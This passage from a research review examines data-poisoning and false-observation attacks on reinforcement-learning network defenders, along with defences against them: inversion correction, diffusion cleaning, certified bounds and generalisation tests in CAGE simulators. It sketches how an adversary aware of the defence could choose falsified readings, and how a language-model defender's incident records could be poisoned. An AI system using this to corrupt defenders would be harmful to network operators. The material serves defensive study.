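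The reasoning behind the defence is soundest when the false readings have distorted the agent's estimates but not yet changed which action looks best, because only then do the two searches share an action. Correction is still worthwhile in that case. If the adversary only hides A, isolating A remains the best action, but its value falls from 3.0 to 2.6 and the learning target falls from 3.5 to 3.14. Marking A as compromised restores both.

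*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports that a true state and its falsified version typically share the same optimal action in practice. This is encouraging, but the work assumes that the falsified state is within a small distance of the true one, which may not hold when a node's status is misreported. The defender also has to judge by its current Q-values, which are poor early in training and may already reflect poisoned data.

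### Results with and without an attack

Han and colleagues tested the inversion defence against their strongest attack, in which the adversary knows 51 of the 100 nodes and plants two pairs of false readings per step. In separate tests, the defender assumed one, two or three pairs. On average, the defence cut the share of runs in which the adversary compromised the critical server from almost 100% to under 30%.

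The defence helped even when it assumed the wrong number of falsified pairs, so it does not have to reverse the attack exactly. A defender that assumes one pair can correct at most two of the four false readings. A defender that assumes three pairs changes six readings, at least two of which were true.

The results also suggest that the search does not usually strengthen wrong actions, or the server would have kept falling in most runs. The right action may often survive the attack, or the search may often find the false readings even from a wrong starting point, as it did in the example. The defence may also work by turning the adversary's carefully chosen errors into arbitrary ones, which might be enough because random false readings did little harm. Counting how often the search finds the falsified nodes would help to decide between these explanations, as would a comparison with a defender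 that reverses readings at random.

The test without an attack gives some support to the last explanation. The procedure has no threshold for leaving readings unchanged, so it alters clean data too. If the three-node agent was correctly told that only A was compromised, the defence would mark A as clean and B as compromised. Yet when the defender wrongly assumed two pairs of false readings per step on the 100-node network, the agents still learned the optimal actions in most cases. In the DDQN runs where they did not, they preserved only one node fewer.

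The larger drawback is that the countermeasure slows training significantly. The defender does not know which nodes are on the adversary's lists, so it has to search all 100 for every experience. The adversary searches only the ten on its lists and causes no obvious delay to training. The group proposed searching only the nodes where a false reading does the most damage. That would be faster, but an adversary who learned which nodes those were could falsify others.

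### Cleaning the data by other means

The inversion defence uses value estimates to assess each experience, but the poisoning may have distorted those estimates. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training separate models to clean the data. These are diffusion models, neural networks that learn to remove noise. The first is trained with enough added noise to make clean and corrupted samples hard to tell apart, which keeps it from memorising the corruption. It then estimates how much noise each original sample contains and flags the suspicious ones. The second model learns from the remaining samples and repairs the flagged ones.

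The researchers corrupted 30% of the data. In the adversarial version, they chose the changes to minimise a value function, which resembles the aim of the attack on the network agent. Cleaning the data first improved the learning algorithms' performance by an average of 24.41%. Discarding the corrupted samples did not fully restore performance, apparently because it broke up the sequences of events.

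The method would need adapting for the network defender. It was built for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset collected beforehand, and for noise in continuous measurements. It also learns what clean data look like from the uncorrupted 70% of the dataset, whereas the adversary on the network may poison every experience.

Part of its advantage comes from looking at several consecutive steps together, while the inversion defence looks at one experience at a time. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) gives a general reason to use past observations, since an agent that remembers them can detect patterns in the falsification and potentially earn more reward than any agent without memory. In this network, the intruder cannot skip nodes, so a compromised node with only clean neighbours is suspicious, as is a compromised node that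 becomes clean although nobody has patched it. Checking for these patterns would sometimes raise false alarms, because the detection system misses 10% of compromised nodes.

### Adversaries who know the defence

In their 2018 review of earlier defences, Han and colleagues warned that most had been tested only against weak attacks, from adversaries assumed not to know about the defence. They cited Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who defeated ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs to classifiers. Carlini and Wagner concluded that adding randomness to the neural network was the most effective defence so far, because it makes attacking that network as hard as creating an attack that transfers from another model. This would probably help the network defender little, because transferred attacks worked well against it. Han's group planned to study adversaries who know the defence, but the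 later test of the inversion defence used an attack designed without taking that defence into account.

An informed adversary could rehearse the defender's search on its surrogate. It would then choose the false readings that do the most damage after the defender's correction:

$$\min_{\delta}\ Q\big(s' + \delta + \delta'(\delta),\ a'\big)$$

Here $a'$ is the best action in the true state and $\delta'(\delta)$ is the defender's correction in response to $\delta$. With two pairs per step, eight possible false positives and two possible false negatives, there are at most 28 combinations to try. Simulating the defender's search over the 51 visible nodes for each combination would take about 1,400 evaluations, which is slow but feasible. The adversary's partial view gives the defender some protection, since the real search also covers 49 nodes missing from the surrogate.

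Experiments elsewhere show that this kind of adversary can be a serious threat. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked trained agents that see images, using full knowledge of the agents' policies and defences. The agents lost much of their reward under every defence tested, including those that use past observations to reconstruct the true state. One version of the attack feeds the agent a self-consistent false history, so checking for contradictions between consecutive steps may not detect it. The result may not carry over from evasion attacks on images to poisoned network readings, but it shows that memory alone is not a sufficient defence.

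Certified defences take a different approach. They guarantee a minimum level of performance against every attack up to a certain size, whatever the adversary knows. Three members of the original group, Paul Montague, Sarah Erfani and Benjamin Rubinstein, worked on one for offline reinforcement learning. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add calibrated random noise to the updates during training, a technique from differential privacy. The noise limits how far any small set of records can influence the result. If $J$ is the expected total reward after training on clean data and $\tilde{J}$ the same after poisoning, one form of the guarantee is

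$$\tilde{J} \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\,(J - b\,\eta)$$

where $b$ is the highest possible total reward, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ describe how much the permitted number of altered records can affect training. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a negligible $\eta$, the agent keeps at least 61% of its expected reward.

On the Atari game Freeway, they could guarantee a performance drop of less than 50% with 7.17% of the training trajectories poisoned, compared with only 0.008% for an earlier method. On Breakout, another Atari game, the figures were 2.05% and 0.0075%. More noise gives stronger guarantees but a worse agent. At the highest noise level, the average reward of a Deep Q-Network agent with no poisoning fell from 20.1 to 16.0 on Freeway and from 385.4 to 268.4 on Breakout.

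These guarantees cover far too little poisoning to protect the network defender from the attacks. A trajectory corresponds to one training episode, and the adversary in the 2018 experiments poisoned every episode, even when it could tamper with only the first three steps of each.

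## What later tests show about learned network defenders

A learned defender can fail through poisoning or evasion. It can also fail without tampering if the intruder or network differs from those it trained on. The Melbourne experiments measured poisoning, but evasion may have caused part of the damage, since false readings also mislead an agent when it acts. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on the original networks. Later researchers have mostly tested how trained defenders cope with unfamiliar conditions. These tests are more relevant to the group's assumptions than to its poisoning results.

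Five of those assumptions matter most: the adversary can alter the training data, the defender keeps learning after deployment, each node is either compromised or clean, the intruder follows a fixed rule, and the defender sees the whole network.

Many of the later tests use CybORG, a network simulator, and the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions built on it. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), by Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, all at DST Group, compares the entries to the second challenge. Hierarchical deep reinforcement learning, in which one agent chooses among specialised ones, did best of the four classes of method. One of the other classes used no deep reinforcement learning, so the comparison partly fills a gap in the Melbourne work, which didn't compare its agents with simpler defences.

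### Tampering with the training data

Researchers at the US National Security Agency and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, disputed the first assumption. In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) called it unrealistic to assume that an adversary can alter observations or rewards directly. They cited earlier work on software-defined networks that makes this assumption. A network defender learns from logs and traffic data, which cryptography can protect. In their view, an adversary able to rewrite those records would be so strong that it would not need to attack through the learning agent. A shorter companion paper, *Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021), repeats the objection and cites the Melbourne group's second paper.

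If they are right, a defender is safer than the Melbourne results suggest, though probably still only partly protected. Encryption protects a reading on its way to the controller, but it does little if the intruder already controls the machine that sends it. The intruder could then still create false negatives, which the 2018 attack depended on more than false positives.

Molina-Markham and colleagues also tried to corrupt training through the intruder's behaviour alone. On a 10-node network, their defender could isolate a host or move it to a decoy network, and the reward favoured trapping the intruder there. When the intruder used known techniques to steal a file, the best version of the defender let the intruder steal a fake one from the decoy network and earned an average reward close to the maximum of 1. When the intruder added actions that ordinary users also perform, the defender failed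 to learn a suitable policy with the same settings, and the intruder stole its target most of the time.

This result extends the Melbourne finding to an adversary with much weaker powers, but it has two possible explanations. The deceptive intruder may have done lasting damage to what the defender learned, or it may only have been harder to stop because it behaved like an ordinary user. The researchers could have separated these effects by taking the defender trained against the deceptive intruder and testing it against the ordinary intruder.

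### Defenders that stop learning

Most of the later defenders stay fixed after training, which should make them less vulnerable to poisoning but more vulnerable to changing conditions. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say they know of no defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning, so the Melbourne group's defender, which keeps learning while in use, is still hypothetical.

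A middle course is to update the defender without learning from the live network. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) addresses the concern that a defender's policy may degrade as attackers acquire new capabilities. Its method first learns how a simulated intruder would use new actions, such as denial of service or stealthy exploitation, and then adapts the defender to them. An adversary would have to reach the simulation to poison this training.

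Retraining a defender can give unpredictable results even without an attack. Rice and colleagues repaired faults in the training program for KEEP, a published defender for the fourth CAGE challenge, then retrained it three times from different random starting points. The average scores ranged from −317 to −190, where zero is best, compared with −191 for the published model. Researchers who run a poisoning experiment only a few times could mistake that spread for the effect of an attack, though the Melbourne group's main effect was too large to be explained this way.

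### What the defender can see

Real machines can be in more states than compromised or clean, but the Melbourne agents received only one bit per node. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes the second CAGE challenge, in which the defender receives four bits about each of 13 hosts. The extra detail gives an adversary more to falsify, but it also helps the defender check a suspicious reading. No later experiment appears to have isolated the effect, so it is unclear whether more detailed observations would help the defender or the adversary.

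A defender that sees only part of the network should be more fragile because it has fewer readings to compare. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning in security, including the Melbourne group's from 2018. They cite perfect knowledge of the network's state as one assumption that can make a method impractical, though they do not publish verdicts on individual papers. The fourth CAGE challenge drops this assumption and divides the defence among several agents, each with a partial view.

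The evidence is better on false alarms, which the Melbourne agents met only when an adversary planted them. In *The MAL Simulator*, a 1% rate of false alerts ruined a learned defender, but a hand-written rule did almost as badly, so learned defenders aren't the only ones with this weakness. The rule's mean return fell from −6,147 to −61,653, while a defender that did nothing scored about −81,000. A learned defender trained with noisy alerts scored −9,614 when there were no false alerts, a loss about 50% larger than that of the version trained without noise.

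*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) then tested the noise-trained defender on a cyber range, a more realistic network built for security exercises. The defender kept the combined cost of attack and defence lower than a hand-written rule did. This is encouraging, especially since the defender had trained in a much simpler simulation. However, the paper concludes that the approach is far from practical for a real organisation because it is sensitive to false alerts.

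The benefit of training with noise fits the Melbourne result for random errors, since an agent can learn to discount errors when they appear in its training but not when it trains only on clean alerts.

Researchers in this field have given less attention to attacks that deceive an agent after training. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (2025) ranks inputs and moments by how much damage a false observation does. It also tests whether an attack works on agents with other architectures or training algorithms, much as the Melbourne group did for poisoning. The tests use a purpose-built strategy game called CyberStrike, so they are only indirect evidence about defenders of real networks.

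### Intruders that change tactics

*Using Online Planning and Acting to Recover from Cyberattacks* criticises the 2018 paper for leaving out typical attacks on software-defined networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Scalable and QoS-Preserving DDoS Mitigation* (2026), by other researchers, uses the same learning method, DDQN, to limit floods of hostile traffic, one of the most common attacks, in such networks.

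Han and colleagues had planned to replace their fixed intruder with a second learning agent. Gabirondo-López, Egaña and colleagues (2021) did something close to this in *Towards Autonomous Defense of SDN Networks Using MuZero Based Intelligent Agents*. They treated intrusion as a two-player game and trained their system by self-play with MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. They connected the system to a network controller only after training, so a live intruder could not poison it in the way the Melbourne group studied. Self-play should make a defender less dependent on one opponent's habits, although it can prepare the defender only for moves the simulated game allows.

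A defender that has met only one intruder can depend on it heavily. McFadden and colleagues showed this in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the second CAGE challenge. It has two scripted intruders: B-line heads straight for the critical server, while Meander tries to take the whole network on the way. The defenders' average scores were as follows, with zero the best possible:

| Intruder in training | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander |
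|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

A defender trained against both intruders avoids the worst results, but it loses about twice as much to B-line as the specialist trained only against B-line. When the test mixed the two intruders, the defender trained on both scored −60.2 and the B-line specialist scored −61.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Training against both made the defender's results more even, but hardly better on average than those of the better specialist. The Melbourne agents also trained against a single intruder, so they might preserve fewer nodes against one that takes a different route.

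Some designs do better against unfamiliar intruders. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) represented the network as a graph of connected machines and tested their defenders, without retraining, against two new intruders, "sleepy" versions of B-line and Meander. The graph-based defenders generalised better than a leading competition entry and exploited the new intruders' weaknesses. This is evidence of robustness, but the intruders were not designed to beat these defenders.

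In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) did design such opponents. They trained a language model to write intruder programs against each of four fixed defenders in the fourth CAGE challenge, without falsifying any readings. For comparison, they trained ordinary reinforcement learning intruders. One of the defenders was KEEP, which comes from the same line of graph-based work. H-MARL is a hierarchical defender with two versions, one coordinated by expert rules and the other by a learned policy.

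| Defender | Standard intruder | Ordinary learned intruder | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL, expert rules | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| H-MARL, learned policy | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Independent agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |

Trident made the defenders' scores 628% worse on average, while the ordinary learned intruders made them 36% worse. One defender did much better against its learned intruder than against the standard one, so an intruder that learns is not necessarily more dangerous than a scripted one. In CyberWheel, a second simulator in which higher positive scores are better, the ordinary learned intruder did more damage than Trident. It cut the defender's score from 4,575 to −66, while Trident cut it to 36.

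An attacker may not need a language model to do this kind of damage. Rice and colleagues wrote an intruder by hand that moves faster towards full control of a machine than the standard one and spends more of its time disrupting services. Against it, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116. The score of the expert-rule version of H-MARL fell from −136 to −843, almost exactly as far as it had against Trident. Yet KEEP scored between −99 and −206 against eight other scripted intruders, and it lost fewer points to seven of them than to the standard one.

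A harsher intruder would cause greater losses for any defender, so poor generalisation can't explain the whole loss. KEEP recovered 67% of the extra loss when Rice and colleagues added a simple rule that was given the true list of compromised machines and restored them. So much of the damage was avoidable in principle, but no real defender has that information. The test doesn't show whether KEEP lacked the information it needed or made poor use of what it had.

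Smaller differences in CAGE scores are less reliable. The simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, even if it discards the order because the agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check that stops H-MARL from sending such orders, its score fell by 146 points, although it carried out the same actions. The scores of identical copies of a defender can also differ by up to 15 points by chance. Neither problem is large enough to explain a sixfold loss.

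### Unfamiliar network layouts

The Melbourne agents have a fixed input for every node and link, so an agent trained on the 32-node network could not take the state of the 100-node network as input. A graph-based defender avoids this problem by applying the same learned calculation to each machine and its neighbours, however many there are. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman (2025) added extensions of this kind to a standard agent so that it could defend networks of different sizes and shapes without retraining. *ATMoS+* has the same aim for software-defined networks, and the order of the hosts in its input makes no difference.

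Such designs respond to a known weakness. According to *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), earlier tests found that hierarchical and ensemble defenders performed considerably worse when they faced unseen attack strategies and network features. Training on varied layouts may also help, though the evidence is limited. In one comparison by Rice and colleagues, a version of KEEP trained on a single layout finished 70 points behind one trained on many, after leading at all four earlier checkpoints.

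None of these tests involved poisoning. Because a graph-based defender applies the same calculation to every machine, false readings about a few machines could distort its decisions across the network. But accurate readings from the other machines could outweigh the false ones. Repeating the Melbourne attack on such a defender would show which effect is stronger.

### Defenders built on language models

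A language model can choose defensive actions without first training on the network it protects. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, were the first to combine language-model and reinforcement learning agents in the fourth CAGE challenge. *COHORT* (2026) credits language-model defenders with overcoming two limits of reinforcement learning, whose policies are hard to explain and hard to move to another network. This argument relies on the models' general knowledge. It is plausible but cannot replace tests against intruders built to defeat these defenders.

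If the model's parameters stay fixed in service, the Melbourne attack has no learning process to corrupt. False readings could still distort the model's decisions, and an adversary could also plant them in any record the model keeps of past incidents. The protection also depends on the model's role. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), a language model only designs the rewards, and a reinforcement learning agent still learns the defence from experience. An adversary who could falsify that experience could corrupt the agent's learning, as in the 2018 attack.
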